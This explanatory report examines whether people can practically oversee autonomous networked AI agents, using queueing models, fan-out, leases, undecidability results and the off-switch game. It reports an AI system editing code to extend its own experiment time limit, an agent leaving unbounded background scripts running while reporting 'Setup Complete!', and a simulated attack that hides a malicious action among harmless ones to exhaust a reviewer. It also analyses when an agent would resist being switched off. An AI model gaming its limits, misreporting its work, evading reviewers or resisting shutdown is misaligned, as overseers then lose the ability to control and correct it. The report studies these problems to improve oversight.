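# Feasibility of Human-in-the-Loop Oversight for Autonomous Networked Software

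## What it means to oversee software that acts on its own

Human oversight of autonomous software means watching, correcting and, where necessary, stopping programs that act without a person approving each step. Financial markets and cloud services have depended on such programs for years. More recently, companies and private users have begun to give work to AI agents, which are programs, usually built around a language model, that pursue a goal by taking actions through other software. An agent may run for minutes or days and use many systems. The overseer is the person who is supposed to notice and correct what the agent does wrong. The deployer is the organisation that puts the software to work and sets its permissions.

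### One run, and four places to step in

The AI company Anthropic gives an everyday example in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), in which an employee asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent plans to transcribe each photo, extract the amount and vendor, categorize the expense, and submit it through the company's system. Each action it takes on another program, such as opening an image or filling in a form, is a tool call. After each call, the agent uses the result to adjust its next steps, so the plan may change as it works. When the expenses system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent has no record of the cap, so it asks the employee whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive. If the employee agrees, the agent fetches the policy, continues the task, and reports back at the end.

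*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, identifies four points in an autonomous software run where a person can step in.

- **Before delegation.** The employee or the deployer decides what the agent may touch. Anthropic's products let users set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so an agent might read a calendar freely but have to ask before sending an invitation.
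- **At the plan.** The person reads the proposed steps and changes them before anything happens. Anthropic added a mode for this to its coding agent because users sometimes tune out a long run of approval prompts, the requests to allow or refuse one proposed action.
- **During execution.** The person answers the agent's questions, refuses a step or stops the run.
- **At the output.** The person compares the filed claims with the receipts. By then the finance department may already have the claims, and a correction means asking colleagues to undo something.

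Before delegating a task to the software, the employee can rule out almost any action but has to guess what will go wrong. By the time there is an output to check, the employee can find the actual mistake but may not be able to do much about it.

### Three forms of oversight

With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before the software takes it. With a human on the loop, the software acts on its own while a person watches and can step in. In after-the-fact review, a person examines records or results after the software has acted.

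Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish "in the loop" from "on the loop" by asking what happens if the person does nothing. If the process cannot produce its output without her, she is in the loop, and they call her a gate. If the output appears by default but she could have prevented, changed or overridden it, she is on the loop, and they call her a switch. They point out that a well-known scale of automation from 2000 crosses this line between levels 5 and 6 without marking it. At level 5 the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves, so nothing happens when she is away. At level 6 it goes ahead unless she vetoes the action within a limited time, so her absence doesn't stop it.

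Baum and Laux treat after-the-fact review as a delayed kind of on-the-loop oversight. Their test is whether the person can still intervene before the output takes effect, however many hours have passed. A clerk who reads the week's expense claims before the company pays them can stop a bad one, but after payment the clerk can mostly just change the settings for next week. With software, a late reviewer can sometimes undo the damage, for example by restoring a deleted file from a backup, but cannot recall a leaked password.

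A single system often combines these forms of oversight. Baum and Laux imagine a car that waits for the driver's confirmation before changing lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene, so the driver can only adjust the braking sensitivity beforehand. Agents allow the same mixture. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review by Zhou, Chai and colleagues of how engineers build agents, describes systems that pause before consequential actions, systems that show results for inspection afterwards, and systems that run freely until a risk signal, such as sensitive data or an irreversible operation, triggers a request to a person. Deployers can therefore vary how much an agent does alone by task and by tool.

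Each form of oversight has a weakness. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approving each decision gives the strongest control but is the slowest method, and it turns into rubber-stamping as volume grows. Watching the software depends on vigilance, which fades, and on a signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones. Reviewing overall results works at high volume but detects harm to individuals late.

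Writers on the subject do not distinguish between these forms. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) uses "human-in-the-loop" for an approach in which a person can review and steer an agent throughout execution, which by the definitions above need not involve a gate. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the term to people who give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data. They trace these varied uses to three origins: aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the human's responses help train the model.

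So assessing whether "human-in-the-loop oversight" is feasible means considering approval, watching and later review. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a study of tutors who review logs of students' conversations with an AI system, predicts that later review will become more common as systems become more autonomous, because it scales better.

Baum and Laux define "oversight" more narrowly, reserving the term for the on-the-loop role. That seems too strict for this report, since a person who reads a proposed action and refuses it has surely overseen something. They also deny that someone who must click "approve", and does so without judgement, is an overseer, which is hard to dispute.

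### Why a network makes it harder

A program that runs on one computer and changes only the files there is comparatively easy to supervise, because the overseer can stop it, read its log in one place and restore the files from a backup. Supervision becomes much harder once the program acts across a network.

Many of the systems that autonomous software acts on belong to someone else. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of the European Union's AI Act, observes that third parties often develop or maintain the tools an agent depends on, and that where many agents interact, no single actor can obtain complete information. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a framework by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much one organisation controls. In the simplest case, one organisation governs every agent. In the next, several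 organisations share rules and each controls only its own agents. On the open internet there may be no common rules, and an overseer who stops her own agent has no control over the agent it was interacting with.

For most companies, that last case is still mostly a future prospect. When Reid and colleagues consulted industry in mid-2026, they found that organisations rarely connected agents to one another deliberately and tightly limited what customer-facing agents could do. Consumers were less cautious, and their agents had started to appear as "users" of companies' services.

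People affected by the software's actions also have little say in them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clear effects on third parties in 30 of the artifacts it examined, but rarely found any notice to those people or a way for them to challenge the action. The person who grants permission is often not the one who needs a remedy, so an overseer may never hear of the harm.

Agents also delegate work to other agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) considers a chain in which agent A delegates to B, and B gives part of the job to C. A may be unable to monitor C directly and may have to rely on B's summary, which might be a single line with a completion notice and a quality score. The human overseer is another step removed from C's work. Even with a full record, the overseer has a lot to read. Passi and Singh cite a test in which the five specialised agents of Magentic-One worked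 on a trivia question about which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages and produced a log of 7,230 words. Reid and colleagues add that a failure can pass from agent to agent faster than a person can intervene.

Finally, the software's effects can last after it stops running. *Richard* (2026), which describes a voice assistant for phones, states that closing the voice session does not cancel background tasks, and that cancelling a task does not undo what it has already written to outside systems. Revocation, the withdrawal of the passwords, keys or tokens that let software act, likewise prevents further actions but does not undo earlier ones.

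In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) saw short tasks turn into permanent ones. They gave agents email, chat and the ability to run commands on a server, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. One researcher asked an agent to write the time of its last check into a file and then monitor that file for staleness. The agent started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported "Setup Complete!" When asked what would happen with ten such files, it listed wasted resources and the difficulty of shutting the processes down later, but it left both scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

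The researchers were trying to provoke loops, and the same agent had stopped cleanly in an earlier attempt, so the episode is no basis for estimating how often this happens. But it shows how a person who reads only the agent's final message could believe a job is over while it is still running.

### The goal-plan-execution gap

Older automation mostly follows rules that programmers wrote in advance. Passi and Singh argue that people give an agent discretion as well as tasks, since the agent decides how to reach the goal and then carries out the steps. They call the difference between what someone asks an agent to do and what it does the "goal-plan-execution gap". Errors can occur when the agent turns the goal into a plan (it misreads the request or assumes something false) and when it carries out the plan (a tool fails, or a case comes up that the plan does not cover).

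Their example is The AI Scientist, a system that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. Its developers put a time limit on experiments. When some experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who saw only the finished result would have had no reason to suspect this. A list of failed tool calls might not have revealed it either, because such an edit can succeed without any tool call failing.

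Passi and Singh conclude that failure is a normal part of using agents and that better agents will reduce but not eliminate it. They add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because people grow complacent. Fewer failures are still a gain, though, and whether the loss of attention outweighs that gain is an empirical question.

### Four conditions of effective oversight

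Passi and Singh, drawing partly on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, name four conditions a person would need to catch such failures.

- **Knowledge:** an adequate understanding of what the system can do, where its limits lie and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation:** a sufficient view of what it does, including intermediate steps and assumptions as well as the final output, in a form the person can interpret.
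- **Control:** meaningful power to direct it, for instance by limiting its tools and data or by forbidding certain actions.
- **Timely intervention:** the ability to pause, redirect, roll back or shut down the system before errors compound.

In the expenses run, the employee would have to know that the agent can misread a blurred receipt, see which amount it entered, be able to prevent it from submitting a claim without confirmation, and stop a wrong claim before the company pays it.

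Intervention depends on the other conditions, and Passi and Singh's main complaint is that builders provide ways to intervene without meeting those conditions. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", on the grounds that ChatGPT asks before consequential actions and that users can interrupt at any point. Passi and Singh respond that a pause button doesn't help someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. They suspect builders neglect the other conditions partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work.

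Passi and Singh's list focuses more on what the system and the workplace offer the overseer than on the overseer's own state. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), an earlier account, also has four conditions: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power roughly covers control and intervention, and epistemic access covers knowledge and observation. Self-control and fitting intentions concern the overseer. Someone who is exhausted or wants to finish quickly could have everything on Passi and Singh's list and still approve a bad action.

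### What "feasible" means

From here on, oversight is feasible if a person can in practice prevent, limit or undo serious harm, and the software is still worth using with that oversight in place.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. An overseer's formal presence is not enough to meet this standard because, as Mitchell and colleagues put it, "the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight". An overseer may be required by law or named on an organisation chart and still be unable to change anything. Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements create an illusion of control, because people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

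"Serious" matters because no overseer catches everything, and a taxi fare filed in the wrong category doesn't justify much of anyone's time. "Undo" matters because finding a mistake days later may be good enough if it is easy to reverse. Later review is too late for an irreversible action, one whose effects nobody can undo without unacceptable expense or effort.

A deployer could make almost any agent safe by having an expert check every tool call, but this would fail the condition about cost because, as Passi and Singh note, agents lose much of their practical value if users have to review every action. How much checking is too much depends on what the software saves and what it could damage, so the same agent can be feasible to oversee in one setting and not in another. One employee with ten spare minutes can probably oversee the expenses agent if it can only prepare drafts, but if it can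 also pay claims from the company's account, the money may be gone before the employee checks.

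## Calculating how much a person can supervise

Some limits on oversight can be calculated from how fast the software acts, how long a person takes to respond, and how much there is to read. Hypothetical numbers are enough to illustrate most of these limits.

### The reaction-time condition

Suppose a person is watching an agent when it starts doing something wrong. The person has to notice, decide what to do and give the order to stop, and the order then has to take effect. The reaction window is the time between the first sign of a wrong action and the moment when nobody can prevent or undo its harm any longer. Watching from on the loop can prevent the harm only if

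*time to notice + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect < reaction window*

If the three steps take 30, 60 and 10 seconds, an agent that takes two actions a second will take 200 actions before it stops. If it is drafting replies that go out tomorrow, the window is several hours long and 200 bad drafts are a nuisance. If it is sending the replies, the window for the first one closes almost at once, and the person can at best protect the recipients who have not yet been sent a reply.

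An alarm that cuts the time to notice from 30 seconds to 5 reduces the total to 150 actions. An automated check, which blocks or stops actions in place of a person, could save nearly all of the first 90 seconds and leave about 20 actions. Slowing the agent to one action every ten seconds leaves only 10, and the person doesn't have to be any faster.

Reaction times also vary. Reliability engineers in the nuclear industry use simulator exercises to plot the chance that a crew has not yet diagnosed a fault against the time since the first signal. If only the overseers' average reaction time fits the window, a deployer should expect them to be late quite often.

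Nuclear engineers also use such times to decide which jobs to give an operator at all. *Item B-17*, an issue the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission identified in 1978, concerned a time criterion for operators' safety actions, including whether the plant had to start those actions automatically. According to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, an industry standard sets time requirements for choosing between an operator and a machine.

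### Approvals as a queue

With a human in the loop there is no race, because the action waits for an answer. The cost is that requests pile up in front of the person. If requests arrive at an average rate *a* and the reviewer can handle them at a rate *r*, then in the simplest model the average time from request to answer is

*1 / (r − a)*

If each agent asks for approval every 2 minutes and a review takes 20 seconds, then *r* is 3 per minute and each agent adds 0.5 per minute to *a*.

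| Agents | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 24 seconds |
| 2 | 33% | 30 seconds |
| 3 | 50% | 40 seconds |
| 4 | 67% | 1 minute |
| 5 | 83% | 2 minutes |
| 6 | 100% | grows without limit |

Adding a fifth agent increases the delay by more than adding the second, third and fourth combined. With six agents, the reviewer could keep up only if requests arrived at perfectly regular intervals. Because they arrive irregularly, the reviewer is sometimes idle and cannot make up that time later.

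The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of each other, and that a single reviewer who never tires handles them in order. Review times are assumed to follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are long. The formula also assumes that the agents keep sending requests at the same rate however long the queue is.

That last assumption is often wrong. If each agent stops working until its request is answered, the queue can never be longer than the number of agents. If each agent works for 2 minutes between an answer and its next request, and the other assumptions are unchanged, six agents wait about 43 seconds per request. Twelve agents wait about 2 minutes, so each spends half its time idle. Unlimited growth of the queue is a danger mainly where agents continue with other work, or start further agents, while their requests are pending.

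The assumption about review times can err in either direction. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a more general formula to people who review AI output, in which the average wait before a review begins is

*ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time*

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and *c* is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. With the five agents above, the wait is 50 seconds if every review takes exactly 20 seconds and 100 seconds under the simple model. If nine reviews in ten take 10 seconds and the tenth takes 110, the average review is still 20 seconds, but the wait rises to about 163 seconds because the few long reviews delay everything queued behind them.

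How long a request can wait for review depends on the action. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for controlling agents while they run, compares the average wait with the action's "reversibility window", the time within which someone can still undo it without mounting costs. If the wait is longer, the deployer has to add reviewers, change which actions need a person, or block that kind of action outright. *SARC* also requires the system to refuse requests that nobody answers in time. In the worked example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more is denied if a manager doesn't respond within 600 seconds.

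Comparing averages overstates how many agents one person can supervise, though. In the simple model, 37% of requests take longer than the average. With five agents, the average is two minutes, but 8% of requests take more than five, so a deployer with a five-minute limit would lose that 8%. A second reviewer helps a great deal, since two people sharing the requests of six agents would answer them in about 27 seconds on average.

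The calculation so far assumes that the reviewer works equally well at any load. Bartolucci and Vivo show why a sensible reviewer might not. Each minute spent on one item delays all the others, so as the queue grows, the reviewer does best by letting more items through unread and spending less time on the rest. A short approval queue is therefore poor evidence of good oversight, since the reviewer may be keeping it short by approving items unread.

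Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how fatigue could affect a reviewer's ability to catch dangerous actions. An automated check scored 125 proposed actions of a coding agent for risk and sent those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes until it reached a set number of reviews, called its capacity. After that, its reliability fell by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was sent every action, compared with 42% when it was sent only the 64% with the highest risk scores.

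An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. When the check sent most routine actions to the reviewer, one malicious action hidden among 50 harmless ones was approved 40% of the time. When the check sent only about a quarter of routine actions, the attack failed until the attacker used roughly 100 harmless ones.

Turan acknowledges that these results follow from the assumed fatigue curve and that no human reviewers took part. The simulation shows that asking more often *can* make a system less safe, but finding the point at which it does would require measuring how real people respond.

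### Fan-out: how many agents per person

Robotics researchers had already asked how many machines one person can manage. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define neglect time as the time a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is, roughly, how long the person needs to put it right. (They prefer "interaction effort", since most of it is thinking and hard to time.) The number of robots one person can manage is the fan-out:

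*fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1*

If each agent works for 2 minutes and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 7. The person attends to the agents in turn, and the first is ready again just as the person finishes with the seventh.

*Fan-out*, a later paper by Olsen and Wood, divides a robot's *activity* time by interaction time instead. Activity time includes any part of the interaction during which the robot keeps working. A car keeps moving while the driver steers, but a factory robot stands still during setup. The "plus one" therefore belongs in the formula only if the machine keeps working while the person attends to it. An agent waiting at an approval prompt is not working, so only six of the seven agents are working at any moment.

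Interaction time also grows with the number of robots. In Olsen and Wood's definition, it includes the time to work out which robot needs help and recall what that robot was doing. If this adds 20 seconds to each review, the fan-out in the example falls from 7 to 4. Olsen and Wood also found that tests without a user overestimated neglect time, because people stepped in early when they saw trouble coming or did not trust the robot. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) likewise treats an operator's spare time as dependent on both the robot's autonomy and the interface design.

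Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, made the largest correction. They added the time a machine spends waiting for its operator:

*fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1*

To measure waiting time, an experiment had twelve people each supervise four simulated military drones with one of four levels of computer support. Including waiting time cut the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one person can supervise, by 36% to 67%. The cut was smallest with the most automated support, a form of on-the-loop oversight in which the computer armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

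Operators' failure to notice that a drone needed attention caused more delay than queues did. Drones waited 264 seconds on average when the operator had not realised they needed attention, compared with 35 seconds when they had to wait their turn. In 264 seconds, an agent taking two actions a second would take over 500 actions before anyone began to decide what to do. The exact figures deserve little weight, because there were only three people for each level of support. This kind of delay is also less of a concern for approval prompts, which alert the operator, than for an agent that does the wrong thing without alerting anyone.

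Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which operators performed markedly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the reviewer in the queueing example should supervise at most four agents, though the formula allows five.

Low average workloads can also mislead. The robotics paper *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates from tests of single robots that supervising ten would keep one operator busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. It adds that these averages do not give an upper limit on how many robots might need help at once.

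A more basic problem with applying fan-out to safety is that neglect time measures how long a machine stays productive when left alone, and an agent can be highly productive while it deletes the wrong records. Olsen and Goodrich noticed a mild form of this in robots that close in on a target quickly while heading into a dead end. A fan-out of seven means one person can keep seven agents busy, but to supervise them safely, the reaction-time condition must also hold for each agent.

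### What a sample can catch

A deployer who can't afford to have people read everything can have them read a sample. Suppose reviewers look at a random 5% of actions and recognise half of the bad ones they see. A single bad action then has a 2.5% chance of being caught. If the agent has a bad habit and repeats the same mistake 50 times, the chance of catching it at least once is

*1 − (1 − 0.025)⁵⁰ ≈ 72%*

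Reviewing a sample of the software's actions is nearly useless against a rare disaster but fairly good at finding errors the software repeats. Reviewers first catch a repeated error at its fortieth occurrence on average, so sampling works for these errors only if the first few dozen occurrences do no lasting harm.

The 72% figure assumes that each review is an independent chance to spot the mistake. More likely, some kinds of mistake are easy to recognise and others look fine every time. If reviewers always recognise half the kinds of mistake and never the other half, the chance of catching a mistake within 50 repetitions is only 46%, and more repetitions can't raise it above 50%. The recognition rate is also a placeholder, and only experiments on reviewers can replace it with a measured value. Reid and colleagues recommend that deployers measure their own rate by inserting known errors among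 the approval requests and counting how many the reviewers find.

A fixed team also reviews a shrinking share of a growing workload. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which proposes a review system for AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, proves that if demand grows at a steady rate and review capacity stays fixed, the backlog stays bounded only if the share of work admitted to review falls towards zero at the same rate. If an agent's workload doubles in a year, the 5% sample becomes 2.5%, and the chance of catching the fifty-fold habit drops from 72% to about 47%.

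### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that roughly 10,000 agents worked on it for about 88 hours.

If all the agents ran throughout, the total would be 880,000 agent-hours. At one minute of reading per agent-hour, a full review would take about 14,700 hours, or 167 people reading around the clock for as long as the agents ran. A 5% sample would still need eight people. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company moved agents from other problems partway through, so the true total was lower.

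A minute per agent-hour also allows only a very light skim. OpenAI puts the output at 2.7 million messages and approximately 130 billion tokens, or word fragments. Assuming roughly three-quarters of a word per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute, a person would need about 6.5 million hours to read it all. At that speed, one minute per agent-hour would cover around 0.2% of the text.

Reading everything would be too expensive, but skimming might be affordable. OpenAI told reporters that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million. If reviewers cost $100 an hour, skimming would add about a tenth to that, while reading everything would cost more than forty times as much as the run.

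OpenAI's staff worked at a higher level, giving groups of agents different versions of the problem and moving agents to the most promising one. They used the company's coding tool to consolidate each group's most useful insights and pass them on. OpenAI also says it monitored and isolated the agents, but doesn't describe how. Formalising the proof and checking it in Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal argument, took 17 hours.

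This worked because a proof is much easier to check than to find, and a mistaken proof does no harm while it waits to be checked. Few tasks have both properties. Even here, Lean could confirm that the proof was right, but not how the agents had arrived at it. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on a related problem, asked afterwards whether OpenAI's model had access to drafts he had put into the company's coding tool. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release, though it cannot rule out that de-identified data from his use of its products helped improve its models.

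### Ways around the limits

**Fewer requests.** Reid and colleagues suggest letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions while people still review those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or far-reaching. In the queueing example, halving the requests would let one reviewer handle ten agents in the time five take now. Nobody would review the actions the rules let through, so the rules must sort actions correctly. On a test set weighted towards hard cases, Turan's automated check could catch every dangerous action only by also sending nearly every safe one to the reviewer. The right answers were also unclear, because three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately. The most relaxed judged 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the most cautious judged 45 safe.

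A deployer can give reviewers more time to intervene by holding payments overnight, keeping deleted files for a month or limiting how fast an agent acts. Reid and colleagues propose that the system slow down or pause low-priority agents when reviewers are overloaded. However, deployers often want an agent for its speed. Besanson proposes refusing any action that nobody approves in time. This suits a purchase order, but when an agent is trying to contain a break-in, doing nothing may cause more harm than acting.

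**Summaries.** Reid and colleagues also recommend tools that search, group and summarise agents' records. With six agents, if a summary cuts a review from 20 seconds to 10, the queue no longer grows without limit and an answer takes 20 seconds on average. But the reviewer can catch only what the summary includes, and whatever wrote it may have missed the same thing the agent did. A deployer could measure how many errors the summaries leave out by planting known ones in the full records.

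## What theory says about stopping a running system

The reaction-time condition includes the time a stop takes to work, which the earlier example set at 10 seconds. That is more than enough for a program on one computer. Across a network, nobody can promise a fixed time, because a stop order is a message that can arrive late or not at all.

### Stop orders and revocation

If an overseer presses "stop" and gets no confirmation, she cannot tell whether the network lost the order or the agent's reply. Sending the order again is harmless if a second "stop" has no further effect, but the network can lose that one too. Sometimes the fault she is trying to stop has itself broken the connection, as when an agent floods the network with requests.

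The agent also needs a way to check who sent a stop order. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues point out in *ShutdownMod* (2026) that the order could come from an authorised operator or from an attacker. Outsiders can halt an agent that obeys every stop order, but an agent that distrusts these orders may ignore its own operator. A digital signature lets the agent check whether an order came from an authorised operator.

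Even an order that arrives at once doesn't recall what the agent has already sent to other systems.

Revocation doesn't depend on the agent's obedience, because the systems it acts on reject its requests. But the revocation has to reach those systems. Many services accept a token, a digital pass with an expiry time, without checking with whoever issued it. If a token is valid for an hour and the overseer revokes it just after issue, an agent that takes two actions a second can take up to 7,200 more. If the revocation comes at a random moment within the hour, the average is 3,600. The services could check every action with the issuer, but this adds a message to each action, and the agent can do nothing while the issuer is unreachable.

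### Leases

A lease is a permission that lapses unless someone renews it. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the idea for computers that share files. While its lease ran, a computer could use its own copy of a file without asking the server whether the file had changed. The server would not let anyone change the file until each leaseholder had agreed or its lease had expired. If a leaseholder crashed or lost its connection, the server waited out the lease's term, perhaps ten seconds, and then allowed the change.

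An overseer can use the same mechanism to stop an agent by having the server stop renewing the lease. No message has to reach the agent. If the lease lasts ten seconds and the agent takes two actions a second, it can take at most 20 more actions.

Leases need reasonably accurate clocks. Gray and Cheriton note that a computer whose clock runs slow may keep using a lease that has expired by the server's clock. Checking the expiry time is therefore safer on the systems that receive the agent's actions than on the machine that runs the agent.

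Renewals add little traffic. In Gray and Cheriton's file system, a ten-second lease needed about a tenth of the messages that checking every read would have. The larger drawback is that the agent halts whenever it loses contact for longer than the lease. If the network drops out for 30 seconds once an hour, an agent with a ten-second lease will halt about eight times in an eight-hour run. A one-minute lease would usually keep it running through these interruptions, but would also allow up to 120 actions after the overseer had decided to stop it.

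Better engineering cannot remove this trade-off. Under the CAP theorem, which Eric Brewer conjectured in 2000 and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved in 2002, a system that shares data across a network cannot both answer every request and guarantee that every answer reflects the latest change when a fault splits the network. An agent's permission is shared data. If the agent loses contact with the server that records its permission, it can either wait or keep working, perhaps after the overseer has withdrawn the permission. A lease lets it keep working for a limited time and then makes it wait.

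A deployer can decide separately for each kind of action whether the software should wait or continue when it loses contact. Payments can usually wait until contact returns, but software that controls a cooling pump should probably keep running.

### Stopping, undoing and compensating

Stopping an agent doesn't undo its earlier actions. If nobody can undo them, a new action may still compensate for the harm, such as refunding a customer or correcting a mistaken email, although recipients may still remember the original. Undoing and compensating both require access to the affected systems, so an overseer who revokes all of an agent's access may block the quickest repair.

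Halting halfway can also do more damage than finishing. An agent replacing the password for a company's order database might change it in the database first, then update the 40 servers that use it, one every two seconds. If the overseer stops the agent after 15 servers, 50 seconds before it would have finished, the other 25 stay cut off from the database until someone updates them by hand.

The deployer has to decide in advance what "stop" should mean at each stage of a task. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) raises the same problem for an agent constructing a building. The agent could endanger people nearby if it immediately stops controlling its heavy machinery, but if it has to take down what it has built, parts of the agent must keep running for hours or days.

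### Predicting which programs will do harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no automated check can correctly decide, for every program, whether running it would cause harm. If one could, an overseer would rarely need to stop a running program.

Their proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually finish or run forever. If a perfect harm checker existed, it could be applied to a new program that runs any chosen program in isolation and then, if that program finishes, does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when the original finishes, so the checker could determine whether any given program finishes, which Turing showed to be impossible. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every property of a program's input-output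 behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that "No effective verifier can certify safe behaviour over the full input domain." This would be wrong as a claim about individual programs, because it is easy to prove that a program that prints one harmless sentence and ends is safe on every input. The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) made this point in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), noting that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

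A deployer can therefore choose to run only programs that have been proved safe. This rule excludes many safe programs, but it also excludes every harmful one if the proofs cover the right property. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, suggest building such programs from proven parts, combined in ways that keep the proofs valid. They also describe a filter in which a "judge" program examines each output and replaces any it rejects with an acceptable default. The filter's guarantee depends on how reliably the judge identifies unacceptable outputs, and they acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty.

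Alfonseca and colleagues argue that proofs about restricted programs would not help with a superintelligent machine, because it would have to be able to run any program. CSER replies that engineers could build even a very capable AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs. Many of today's agents write and run their own code, so current practice is closer to what Alfonseca and colleagues describe. But a deployer can limit what that code can access without predicting what it will do, for example by preventing payments by denying it access to the payment system.

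A computer can also stop any program without predicting what it will do, for example by cutting it off after a million steps. Melo and colleagues recommend such a limit and explain that it has to cover the whole run, because an agent calls its language model repeatedly and that loop may never end, even though the model can produce each answer in a limited number of steps.

The theorem also leaves room for checks that are usually right. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that a check's error rate could be arbitrarily small, though never zero. In an earlier version of the paper (2016), they observed that people use smartphones every day without proof that the apps are safe, but doubted that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

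### The off-switch game

Leases and step limits work only if the agent cannot tamper with them or talk the overseer out of using them. Theorists have therefore asked when an agent would have a reason to resist. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed a robot that is considering an action worth *U* to a human. The human knows *U*, while the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot's aim is to do what is best for the human, and it has three options:

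- act at once, which is worth *U*
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- defer, by proposing the action and letting the human allow it or switch the robot off.

A human who always chooses correctly allows the action when *U* is positive and switches the robot off when it is negative. Deferring is then worth *U* or 0, whichever is larger, which mathematicians write as max(*U*, 0). The robot has to compare averages, written E:

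*value of deferring = E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0) = value of the best alternative*

The inequality holds because max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* or 0, so its average can't be less than the average of either.

Suppose a robot is considering an action with an 80% chance of being worth +10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. Deferring to a perfect overseer is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, because she blocks every bad action. The robot should defer unless waiting for her reduces the expected value by more than 4.

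Real overseers miss some bad actions. In one experiment, human reviewers refused only 13.6% of them. If she refuses bad actions at that rate and refuses no good ones, 86.4% of the bad actions go ahead, and deferring is now worth 8 − 0.864 × 4, or about 4.5.

| Bad actions refused | Good actions refused | Value of deferring | Gain over acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 0% | 6.0 | 2.0 |
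| 13.6% | 0% | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 13.6% | 10% | 3.7 | −0.3 |

With the 13.6% overseer, even a small loss from waiting removes the robot's incentive to defer, and an approval queue can easily cause such a loss. The incentive also disappears if she refuses 7% of good actions, because the robot then does better by acting alone. An inattentive overseer therefore lets errors through and gives a well-meaning agent less reason to ask her.

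The robot's incentive to defer also depends on its doubt. If it were certain that *U* was +10, deferring to a perfect overseer would gain it nothing, and deferring to one who sometimes refused good actions would leave it worse off. Refusing to defer can be right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But an agent that is wrongly certain has no reason to accept correction. Designers can't solve this by making the agent doubt everything, because it would then ask too often to be useful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a "fine balance".

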